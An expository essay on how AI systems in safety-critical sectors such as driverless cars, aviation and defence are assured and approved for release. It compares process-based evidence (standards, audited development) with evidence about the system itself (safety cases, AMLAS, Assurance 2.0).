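# Releasing and maintaining AI systems in safety-critical sectors: process and system perspectives on assurance

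## What is decided when an AI system is released

Safety assurance uses evidence and argument to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers have done this for decades for aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and cars, and those industries must now do it for systems that learn part of their behaviour from data. Someone must decide whether such a system is safe enough to enter service, and someone must keep that decision valid as the software and its surroundings change. Specialists disagree about whether the decision should rest mainly on how the developer built and managed the system or on evidence of how the system behaves where people will use it.

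### One release: a driverless car in San Diego

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened its service to everyone in San Diego on October 14, 2026 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved the new territory on November 21, 2025. In January 2026, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve an updated passenger safety plan (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). The CPUC received eight responses and no protests, and approved the plan on August 14 (CPUC, 2026). The approval also covered Sacramento and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026). Waymo began gradually admitting public riders in early September. By then, tens of thousands of people had signed up across San Diego, Denver and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless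 robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

Within those permissions, the company itself decides which version of the driving software goes on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes the procedure. For each release, an internal Safety Board makes the final decision on a question like whether this software version, in these cars, may carry passengers in San Diego, and how many miles it may drive.

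Release approval covers only a specified set of hardware and software in a specified vehicle model for a specified use, here ride-hailing. The San Diego filing names two models, the Jaguar I-PACE and the newer Ojai. Good results in one model do not automatically carry over to the other, and Favarò and colleagues mention extra reviews for a new base vehicle or a new set of sensors.

The release also fixes the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. Waymo's domain in California includes every type of road, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog, but driverless operation stops when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. If a car meets conditions outside the domain, its software should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling over somewhere safe.

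A domain this wide shows what the designers intend, but rather little about how much evidence they have for each part of it. Two cities within it can still differ. Favarò and colleagues point out that the same range of rainfall may be in scope for both, while one gets more rain or gets it less predictably. Waymo says it validates its system in each new area before driving there without a human driver.

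The board also decides the scale of the release. It sets a maximum mileage for the fleet, divides it among cities and spreads the rollout over time. Suppose the engineers can estimate only that a certain kind of crash happens between one and three times in ten million miles. With a cap of one million miles, they should expect between 0.1 and 0.3 such crashes. With a cap of a hundred million miles, they should expect between 10 and 30. A cap does not make the software safer per mile, but it limits the harm a wrong estimate can cause while observations come in.

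The board cannot determine how the version will behave in situations it has not been tested in. On December 20, 2025, power failures knocked out traffic lights across parts of San Francisco, a city Waymo knew well, and the company's cars stalled at junctions. A judge at the CPUC asked about safety and reliability in the episode, and Waymo filed its answers in early 2026. Any release decision is a prediction of how the system will behave. The developer bases it on simulation, closed tracks and public roads, and only later driving can confirm it.

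### Hazards, residual risk and the safety case

A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) look for hazards where a system interacts with its environment. An uncommanded dive is a hazard for an autopilot in flight, but the same code running on a desktop computer endangers nobody. They note that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. Whether a model is safe therefore depends on the vehicle, the place and the use.

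Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have removed some hazards and made others rarer or less severe. The release decision is a judgement about this risk. Waymo (2025) asks whether it is acceptably low "not just in theory, but in practice", and concedes that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show this. One difficulty is that nobody can yet combine all the risks of a driverless car into one number. Software faults, cyberattacks, odd behaviour near cyclists and cars stranded on fast roads involve different kinds of evidence, only some of it numerical. Favarò and colleagues state that Waymo's final aggregation of the risks is qualitative.

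A safety case is the document that sets out the argument for such a judgement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that deploying a system in a particular context is acceptably safe. The argument is usually arranged as a tree, with a main claim at the top, such as that this version is acceptably safe for ride-hailing in San Diego. Below it are narrower claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, copes with dead traffic lights, and stops safely if a sensor fails. Each of these needs evidence, and each step up the tree needs a reason why the evidence is enough. This structure lets critics challenge a specific claim. Someone who doubts the claim about traffic lights can ask for the tests behind it, which is harder to do when there are only test reports and a signature.

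### The 4+1 principles

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, look for what is missing before AI-based systems can reach a level of integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. For software, the conventional standard fits into five statements that engineers call the 4+1 principles. Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York set them out in 2013. In plain words, with the usual measure for each:

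| Principle | Usual measure in conventional software |
|---|---|
| 1. The safety requirements for the software address its contribution to the hazards of the whole system. | Hazard analysis of the aircraft, car or device, from which engineers derive the requirements |
| 2. The intent of those requirements survives as engineers break them down into detailed design. | Reviews, and trace links from each requirement down to the code |
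| 3. The software satisfies the requirements. | Testing, code review, static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it), occasionally mathematical proof |
| 4. Engineers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software design itself introduces. | Failure analysis of the design, with new hazards going back to the systems engineers |
| +1. Confidence in the other four matches the software's contribution to risk. | Integrity levels |

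An integrity level specifies how much rigour is required. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At level A, among other requirements, the developer's tests must show that every logical condition in the code can change the outcome by itself. ISO 26262 sets similar levels for road vehicles.

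The grades exist partly because very low failure rates can't be measured directly. Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure to be so rare that it should never happen in the life of all aircraft of one type, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours. That is more than a hundred thousand years, and no one can fly a test that long. The industry instead requires more careful work where more is at stake, and infers a low failure rate from that care. Much of the later argument stems from this inference.

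Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure of verification, in which engineers check the implementation against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves. Their worst example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where a control function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The requirements had not addressed that fault. In terms of the 4+1 principles, a program can satisfy all its requirements and still kill people if a necessary safety requirement is missing.

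### What a trained model changes

The third principle depends on knowledge that engineers of trained models mostly lack. To show that conventional software meets its specification, engineers rely on understanding how the code works in every circumstance, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this seldom feasible for learned behaviour. A programmer who wants a car to yield at a crossing writes a rule that a reviewer can find. In a neural network, the same behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusted to fit examples, so there is no such rule to review. The network's behaviour at a crossing depends on which crossings were in the training data. The data therefore take over part of the design's role, and engineers have no obvious piece of code to trace the requirement to.

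The specification is also a problem, and would be even if engineers could interpret the network perfectly. People use AI for tasks that they cannot specify in full. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. A human given this instruction fills in the details without help. An automated vehicle has to make the same decisions, but may lack the human's grasp of context. The requirement "yield to pedestrians" does not settle whether a man standing at the kerb looking at his phone is about to cross. Nobody has a complete list of such cases, so a proof that the system meets its requirements would not cover all of them.

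Developers also retrain their systems. An engineer who edits one function in ordinary code can often show that the rest is unchanged, but retraining a network to handle fog better may unintentionally change how it behaves in sunshine. Tests and road miles are evidence about the version that produced them, and how much of that evidence applies to a new version is a matter of judgement. Favarò and colleagues combine test data on the new configuration with driving data from earlier ones that "remain behaviorally relevant", and accept that different mixtures give different degrees of confidence.

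Most models in safety-critical products do not keep learning in service. The developer freezes the model at release, and retraining produces a new version that goes through a new review. This matters because a model that kept adjusting itself in use would soon differ from the one approved for release. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) lists adaptation among the properties that challenge traditional assurance, along with probabilistic behaviour and limited explainability. The US Food and Drug Administration observed in 2019 that the AI devices it had cleared so far typically had "locked" algorithms, and the European aviation regulator's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only models that stay fixed from approval onwards.

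Driving conditions can change after a self-driving fleet's model is frozen. Cities change road layouts, new kinds of scooter appear, and a fleet trained on one city's traffic moves to another. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data used to build a model and what it encounters in use. It can make a release decision out of date even when the software has not changed.

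### Process and product

Because the code is hard to read and the specification has many gaps, the person signing the release must decide what other evidence to rely on. Long before machine learning, certification relied on either tests of the product or checks of the development process. A baby walker gets a certificate when it passes exactly specified tests with measurable results, and the manufacturer's design process hardly matters. Software certification has mostly relied on process checks. The assessor checks that the developer planned, reviewed, tested and documented the work as a standard prescribes, and infers from this that the program is good.

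Habli and Kelly weighed these approaches in *Process and Product Certification Arguments* (SIGBED Review, 2006). They doubted that following a prescribed set of techniques shows that a product has reached a particular level of integrity, and they wanted the argument to centre on evidence about the product. But they kept process in the argument, because a test result is only as trustworthy as the people, tools and procedures behind it.

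The nuclear industry has had the same debate about bought-in equipment. Plants increasingly use commercial digital devices whose makers never followed nuclear standards. Many countries justified their use by assessing the development process, assuming that compliance with accepted practice implied adequate safety. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs* (commercial off-the-shelf embedded digital devices) describes a trend over about twenty years towards explicit safety claims, each with its own argument and evidence.

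AI assurance can be approached from a process perspective, where confidence comes mainly from disciplined and audited development and management, or from a system perspective, where it comes mainly from evidence about how the particular system behaves in its intended environment. "System" is a better word than "product" here because the hazards of a driverless car depend on the streets around it. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards the system perspective. They compare good coding practice to good metal, since an aircraft maker should insist on both but neither shows that the aeroplane is safe. They complain that much of the discussion of AI assurance is still about the equivalent of good metal.

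Hardly anyone defends either perspective alone. Waymo's reviewers look at predicted crash rates and at whether teams have completed their safety analyses and closed their open risk issues on time. Evidence about process can be numerical, such as the share of planned analyses a team has finished, and evidence about the system can be a judgement, such as an expert's assessment of how the car behaves near cyclists, so the system perspective should not be equated with statistics. The central argument of Waymo's safety case is that the company's methods and governance, if applied consistently, will yield acceptably safe releases now and later. This is an argument about a process, but much of that process consists of collecting evidence about the system.

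Favarò and colleagues write that no single criterion dominates the others. This is a reasonable policy when the evidence mostly agrees, but the process and system perspectives disagree about cases where it doesn't. For example, one developer may have impeccable process records but very few miles in the city where its cars would operate. Another may have a good crash record over many miles but be unable to explain how it chose its training data or who approved the last change. Practitioners who normally combine both kinds of evidence can still disagree about which of these two cars should carry passengers.

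## The case for judging release by the development process

No test before release can confirm that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, which is less than one per billion flight hours, so a developer with impeccable records but few test miles has a better case than it might seem. The limits for less severe failures are demanding too. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) gives less than one per 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, which may injure passengers, and less than one per ten million for a hazardous one, which may kill some of them. A system could complete a few thousand test hours without a failure and still have a failure rate far above both limits. People who hold the process perspective conclude that the best available reason to trust a system is that competent people wrote down what it had to do, built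 it in controlled steps and checked one another's work.

Software also doesn't wear out the way a brake pad does. It fails because someone made a mistake in the requirements, the design or (for a trained model) the data, and every copy contains that mistake. Engineers call such faults systematic, and the natural defence is to look for mistakes at the points where people make them. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, applies this reasoning to machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), its presentation to the US aviation regulator, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

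Machine learning strengthens the argument in one respect, because the records of a trained model's development are the closest thing to a design that a reviewer can read. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. An engineer who wants to know why a car overlooks people in fog, for example, may learn a lot from finding that only forty of its training scenes were foggy.

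Process checks are also easier to audit and repeat. Two auditors should agree on whether a developer kept its test data out of training, but they may well disagree on whether a free-form argument shows that a robot is safe. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, concede this, although they criticise the process perspective on other grounds. They took part in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, and discussed safety arguments with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, but found no objective criteria for when an auditor should accept one. They add that very few people know both safety engineering and data science, and that a checklist takes less reasoning, so it can be faster and cheaper.

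### How the standards organise the work

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles that complements two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor or a bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) describes the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800. Developers begin with a safety argument and a set of AI safety requirements. They then manage the data, develop the model, verify and validate it, and monitor it in operation, returning to earlier steps whenever a later one reveals a problem.

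Aviation engineers traditionally draw the development process as a V. They go down the left side from requirements to detailed design, and up the right side from tests of single parts to tests of the whole system. EASA turned this into a W for machine learning. In the first V, developers set requirements for the learned component, prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they convert the trained model into software for the aircraft's computer and verify it again there. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work of finding and correcting errors throughout this process.

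EASA has developed the idea in a series of concept papers. In Issue 02, it warned that the paper's objectives were not yet definitive guidance, though EASA may apply them in individual certification projects. EASA (2026) then consulted until August 12, 2026 on Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and operations with no human present. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

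### A pedestrian at dusk

Suppose a company is building a driverless car, and its hazard analysis finds that the car might fail to brake for a pedestrian at dusk. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Under ISO 26262, engineers grade the hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises, and whether anyone could still prevent the harm. A collision may kill, dusk comes every day, and the car has no driver to take over, so the hazard gets the highest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D. The engineers then require the detector to miss fewer than one in a thousand pedestrians within 50 metres in light between 3 and 400 lux, roughly the range from the end of twilight to sunset. They record this requirement in the safety requirements specification, with a link back to the hazard.

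The company next writes a dataset requirements specification. Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 particularly emphasizes two-way links between each safety requirement and the dataset requirements. For dusk, the company might require the dataset to include children, dark coats, wet roads that reflect headlights, and people half hidden by parked vans. It must also decide how many pedestrians to include. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a statistical rule: if *n* independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To support a limit of one miss in a thousand, the test set needs about 3,000 different pedestrians at dusk, and the detector must find every one. If it misses any, the set has to be larger.

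In data management, people collect the scenes, clean them, label the pedestrians, and divide the scenes into sets for training, tuning and testing. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) say reviewers should confirm that the labels are correct, that the test data are independent of the rest, and that the training process never had access to the test data. Independence is easy to lose with video. If one frame of a woman crossing the road is in the training set and the next frame is in the test set, the detector is tested on nearly the same image it was trained on. The company should therefore split the data by drive or by place, and its dataset record should show where each scene came from, who labelled it, and which set it went into.

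Training involves many choices, including the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the formula that scores its errors, and when to stop. For example, the engineers might penalize a missed pedestrian more than a false alarm. They record these choices and the exact version of the data in a model description and a training log so that someone else could repeat the run.

Model verification measures the detector on the test set to estimate how much worse it will do in use than it did in training. The test set has to stand in for the dusk scenes the car will meet, because engineers don't know their true mixture. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 5,000 in the training set and one in 400 in the test set. It has failed the requirement, and the gap suggests that it fitted its training scenes too closely. The engineers find that most of the misses involve dark coats on wet roads,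 and go back to the data requirements. They also need fresh test data, because they have used the old set to improve the detector. Agogino and colleagues would also have them check robustness, meaning that small input changes, such as camera noise, do not change the intended behaviour. The verification report should contain the failed attempt as well as the final result.

During integration, engineers convert the network to run on the car's computer, often removing parts of it or storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs faster and uses less memory. After these changes, a detector that had barely found a dark figure against a dark hedge may miss it. The engineers rerun the tests and keep an integration report that identifies the exact software and compares its results with the trained model's.

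After verification has shown that the detector meets its requirement, validation of the whole car should show that meeting it keeps pedestrians safe when the detector works with the brakes, the planner and the other sensors. The company might test the car with dummies on a closed track at dusk, then under supervision in town. The validation report becomes evidence in the safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires a new approval for any modified AI system before it goes back into operation.

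An auditor can now follow the trail from a hazard to a track test and see who decided what, but a complete trail may still contain poor requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues work through a real derivation for software that checks whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the steering wheel. One requirement is at least 99% accuracy, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another is that the software must compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation counts as a classification, the software makes at least 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors instead of one. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list only as a proof of concept, and a reviewer has a good chance of noticing the conflict because both figures are written down, but no step of the derivation removed it.

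### The same steps for a helicopter

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a real aviation case. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their weight, so operators add up deliberately pessimistic figures for airframe, crew, fuel and payload. A team from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA trained a network to estimate the weight at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, using 25 readings taken at two per second. The team assumed level C, the level for software whose failure would be classed as major, and applied the W-shaped process and the draft of ED-324 to the estimator.

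For conventional software, an engineer can specify which output should follow from which input. Valot and colleagues could not, because they have no formula that connects the 14 parameters to the weight. Most of their requirements are therefore about errors and limits:

| Requirement | What the estimator must achieve |
|---|---|
| Performance | On test data, a mean error below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight; the estimates must also explain more than 80% of the variation in true weight |
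| Generalisation | At least 99% probability that both figures, for all data in the operational design domain, lie within 5% of their test values |
| Numerical stability | The smallest possible change in the inputs shifts the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, by less than 0.001 |
| Robustness | No input within the specified ranges pushes any calculation in the network outside its own range |
| Replication | The version on the aircraft's computer gives exactly the same output as the trained model |
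| Speed | One estimate takes less than a millisecond |

To meet the robustness requirement, the team replaced the network's original functions, whose outputs could grow without limit, with functions that cut off at fixed bounds. This is a good example of a disciplined process removing a possible failure before it occurs in flight. Valot and colleagues conclude that the result is suitable for existing avionics computers.

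The statistical requirements are weaker evidence of safety. The 99% figure holds only if later flights resemble the test flights. A mean can also hide rare large errors. For example, an error of 30% of the maximum weight on one takeoff in 200 would add only 0.15 percentage points to the mean error. Agogino and colleagues note that the usual measures of model performance are hard to relate to safety objectives. The records show that the estimator meets its 3% requirement, but somebody still has to show that 3% is safe enough for the warning system that uses the estimate.

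### The unfinished aviation standard

ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983, is meant to turn this kind of work into an agreed standard. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for neural networks, the standard reuses as much of the existing aviation guidelines for software and hardware as possible, and regulators will probably recognise it as a means of compliance with their upcoming rules.

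The joint committee has existed since 2019. In August 2025 it was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. Tan notes that on October 2, 2026, EUROCAE listed the standard as a draft due on December 31, 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the next meeting for December 7 and the supporting information and use cases for mid-2027.

The first issue will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only functions that the hazard analysis places at level C or below. The committee describes this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, which is sensible, but it weakens the argument from rare failures. At level C, some 300,000 flight hours without a failure would support the required rate, and a large fleet can fly that many. At levels A and B, testing cannot realistically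 show that a system meets the required rate, so assurance would have to depend almost entirely on careful development. The committee is not yet willing to rely on its own process for machine learning at those levels.

Developers also complain that aviation standards do not fit the way they work. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a recurring mismatch between machine learning, where teams try something, look at the data and try again, and the standards, which require them to complete documents and pass gates in a fixed order. The W-shaped process allows loops during training and implementation, but it ends with testing. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* proposes adding an operation phase, so that what operators learn in service leads to the next version.

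### The US defence framework

The US defence framework has included work after release from the start. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the Department of Defense and two research organisations, and it appears in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. It has three phases and covers systems ranging from data analysis to autonomous vehicles.

To *prepare* for assurance, developers describe the mission, the system, its AI components, and how people will use and might misuse it. The overall claim is that, within its scope, the system will do its job without unacceptable risk. Developers break this into smaller claims and decide in advance what evidence would count for each and who may accept it. They record all this in an assurance plan, which also covers monitoring, incidents and modifications after the system enters service.

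To *establish* assurance, they plan an assessment, carry it out, analyse the results, fix the problems they found, and check that the fixes worked. Early rounds are exploratory, and later ones take place under realistic conditions. They collect the evidence in an assurance case, and the phase ends only when the people named in the plan accept the case for the overall claim.

The activities that maintain assurance have no fixed order. Operators watch for anomalies and data drift, and someone controls which version runs where. The developers reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when an unanticipated risk appears. Any of these activities can send the system back to an earlier phase. Assurance lapses if people use the system outside its scope.

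Kapusta and colleagues expect a common process to catch dangers that separate departments miss. A security team may test a robot's software for the usual vulnerabilities while a safety board checks its mechanics, and neither may notice that a printed pattern in front of the camera can make the robot swerve. They also expect clear requirements to speed up deployment. Both expectations are plausible, but the paper contains no trial of either. Kapusta and colleagues also concede that programmes need more detail before they can apply the framework.

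The framework also sets no level of performance or acceptable risk and leaves the choice of assessment methods to the developer. Two teams could follow it faithfully and release systems that differ greatly in safety. But the framework does require each team to write down its standard of proof before the results come in, which makes that standard harder to lower later.

### Do integrity levels carry over to AI?

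Many safety standards use tables to link the level of risk to the development work required. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, engineers determine the integrity level of a safety function and then choose from the methods listed for that level at each development step. Adler and Klaes argue that extending this approach to AI by adding tables of methods for data and training would not work.

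The argument starts from a modest requirement that, at a given safety integrity level, the new methods should be as effective for AI as the old ones are for ordinary software. Nobody can check this, because the standards contain no measure of how effective the old methods are. IEC 61508 sets target failure probabilities for each level, but engineers apply them only to random hardware faults, and the standards treat all software faults as systematic. A new table of methods for AI therefore can't be calibrated against the old one.

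AI would fall far short of the hardware targets if they were applied to it. At the highest level, a safety function may fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. In 2022, Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers had applied many good-practice measures. Models have improved since, and one misclassified image doesn't necessarily cause an accident, because a car records a pedestrian in many successive frames, often with several sensors. But engineers can't multiply the frames' error rates to get the overall error rate, because the cause of an error in one frame, such as a dark coat at dusk, is often present in the others.

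Adler and Klaes also object that the argument behind a process standard remains implicit. An auditor can check every document the standard requires without reading why those documents show that the system is safe. This does little harm as long as its writers' assumptions hold, for instance that safety functions are fairly simple. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a case where an assumption failed. Their hands-off driving function is meant for motorways, but the software may mistake a parallel road for one. The ISO 26262 analysis gave this hazard no integrity level, on the grounds that the driver is responsible for using the function in the right place. Yet the car itself wrongly offers to take over the steering, and the driver may well accept. An analysis under ISO 21448, with the same ratings for severity and controllability, found a hazard that needed further work.

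Standards bodies have kept looking for general rules. Adler and Klaes observed in 2022 that the draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, was moving toward such rules. The final report, which ISO and IEC published in 2024, sorts AI technology by whether engineers can apply the existing functional safety standards to it as they are, only with additional measures, or not at all. A technical report contains no requirements, and the committee went on to prepare a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would contain them and succeed the report.

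Defenders of prescribed methods can accept much of this criticism, because they don't need to claim that a method delivers a known failure rate. The methods work as a minimum that stops a company from repeating errors other companies have already made, such as test images that slipped into the training set, wrong labels, or a converted network that no longer behaves like the original. Any of these can make an excellent test result worthless, so developers should clearly check for them, even without a measure of how effective the checks are. The hands-off example partly supports this reply, since a second prescribed analysis caught what the first had missed. The clean record of verification that Bloomfield and Rushby report for modern aircraft also partly supports it, although that record comes from code that reviewers could read.

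A minimum helps only if developers can meet it, and it is not always clear that they can for machine learning. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* reports criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all. MLEAP, a research project that EASA initiated, encountered this difficulty with data. To judge whether a dataset is complete and representative, developers would have to know the full range of relevant conditions and how often each occurs. The company in the dusk example can document its 3,000 pedestrians perfectly without knowing what share of real pedestrians they resemble.

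The reply also supports a weaker claim than the process perspective originally made. A regulator has good reason to refuse a release if the company cannot say where its test data came from. Knowing the source tells the regulator that the company avoided one familiar error, but not how often the car will fail to detect a person at dusk. Adler and Klaes would have the developer argue, for each system, that the measures it chose are sufficient for that system. AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety cases for machine learning, takes the same approach.

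## The case for judging release by the system itself

A developer can follow every step of a good process and still release a dangerous car. The hazard analysis may omit a hazard, the test scenes may differ from real streets, and a network that passed its tests will still make some errors. People who hold the system perspective therefore want each release to be justified by an argument about the specific version being released and the place where people will use it.

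British industries adopted this approach largely in response to accidents. The nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets goals and the operator must show how it meets them. The reasoning is that operators know their own systems best, and that detailed rules soon fall behind a fast-changing technology.

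### A small safety case and how to defeat it

Suppose a company wants to show that its driverless car will stop at stop signs. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through a detector for such signs. One branch of a safety case for the car might contain the following (the 80 metres and the 95% come from their example, and the rest is invented):

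| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car recognises stop signs early enough to stop comfortably. |
| Context | One car model with one type of camera, on British roads |
| Argument | The claim holds if the detector finds signs within 80 metres and the car can stop within 80 metres. |
| Evidence | In tests, the detector found the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres. In track tests, the car stopped in time from 40 mph. |
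| Assumption | The test images resemble what the camera will record in service. |

Engineers often draw such cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which puts contexts and assumptions beside the tree of claims.

A critic notices that the car may meet a stop sign on a country road with a 60 mph limit. If it brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is *v*²/2*a* = 26.8²/6, or about 120 metres, so the claim is false on that road. Philosophers call this counter-argument a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For example, if the company took its test images in Germany with a different camera, the claim may still be true, but the test results are a poor reason to believe it.

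*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a GSN extension for drawing these challenges. The critic attaches a counter-claim, with its own evidence, to the part of the argument it attacks. If the challenge succeeds, the diagram shows that part as defeated, and the company has to respond. It could keep the car off roads with limits above 40 mph. At 40 mph, the same braking takes 53 metres and leaves about a second and a half to detect the sign and react. This restriction would be a good outcome, because the challenge would have changed where the car may drive and not just the wording of the case.

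### Weighing evidence in Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends that developers look for defeaters as systematically as they look for hazards, and record the search as part of the case. It also recommends making the steps of the argument deductive wherever possible, so that a claim must be true if all the claims below it are true. For example, a company might argue that its detector is safe because engineers have dealt with missed signs, false signs and signs in the wrong place. This is not yet deductive, because there may be some other dangerous kind of error. The company has to add a "side claim" that there is none, and support it. When every step is deductive, any doubt about the conclusion must be a doubt about one of the stated claims.

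They are also stricter than usual about evidence. A test result may be just what one would expect if the claim were true, and still be worthless because one would expect it if the claim were false too. One measure they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares these two likelihoods. For evidence *e* and claim *c* it is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

Suppose a detector passes a test in light mist. A detector that can cope with fog would pass 95% of the time, and one that can't would pass 85% of the time. The measure is 0.10/1.80, or about 0.06, so the company learns very little from the result. If the test uses thick fog and the figures are 90% and 5%, the measure is about 0.89. Passing in thick fog is much stronger evidence, even though a good detector is slightly more likely to fail that test.

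Bloomfield and Rushby think "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough to describe these likelihoods, and in most cases they don't recommend using numbers. Their example is a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether a test outcome is correct. If the engineers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, but some requirements have changed since then, that validation is no evidence about how the oracle handles the changed requirements.

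Under Assurance 2.0, an assurance case is good enough when its developers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Developers can refute a doubt, change the system or the case to remove it, or knowingly accept it as a residual risk. This still leaves a lot to judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, notes that Assurance 2.0 gives no threshold for how weighty the evidence must be, so practitioners have to propose one for each system and its risks.

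### AMLAS: an argument for each stage of development

A company could write a safety case after finishing its detector, and build it from whatever evidence it happened to have. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is meant to prevent this. It has six stages that run alongside development, and each comes with a template for part of the argument. Paterson and colleagues fill in the templates for the stop-sign detector:

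| Stage | What the developer must argue | For the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's safety requirements follow from the hazards of the whole car. | Find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a false sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model preserve the meaning of those on the component. | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage. |
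| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. | Remove German signs that don't exist in Britain, train the people who label the images, and add synthetic images of heavy rain. |
| 4. Learning | The choice of model and training method suits the requirements. | Start from YOLO, a widely used object detector, and pick the version with the best trade-off between missed and false signs. |
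| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers never used. | Find the level of fog at which the precision drops below 0.90. |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold inside the car. | Repeat the tests after converting the model to lighter software that stores its numbers less precisely. |

(Mean average precision is a score that combines how many objects a detector finds, how many false ones it reports and how well it places them.)

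The stages look much like the steps in ISO/PAS 8800 or the W-shaped aviation process, but AMLAS also requires the developer to explain, at each stage, why the work is sufficient for this detector and its hazards. In the data stage, for instance, the example requires images for each viable combination of six features, such as rain and glare. With three or four levels per feature, there are up to 1,728 combinations. To justify a claim that the dataset is complete, the developer needs to explain how it covered them or why it left some out. A reviewer can also see that snow is not one of the features.

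Verification shows both the strength and the limits of this kind of evidence. For some networks, engineers can use a tool called DeepCert to prove that simulated fog below a certain density will not make the model misclassify any image in the verification set. In an illustration by Paterson and colleagues, a detector violates its requirement once the fog exceeds 0.5 on the tool's scale. The developer still has to argue that fog on real roads will stay below this level and that the simulation resembles real fog.

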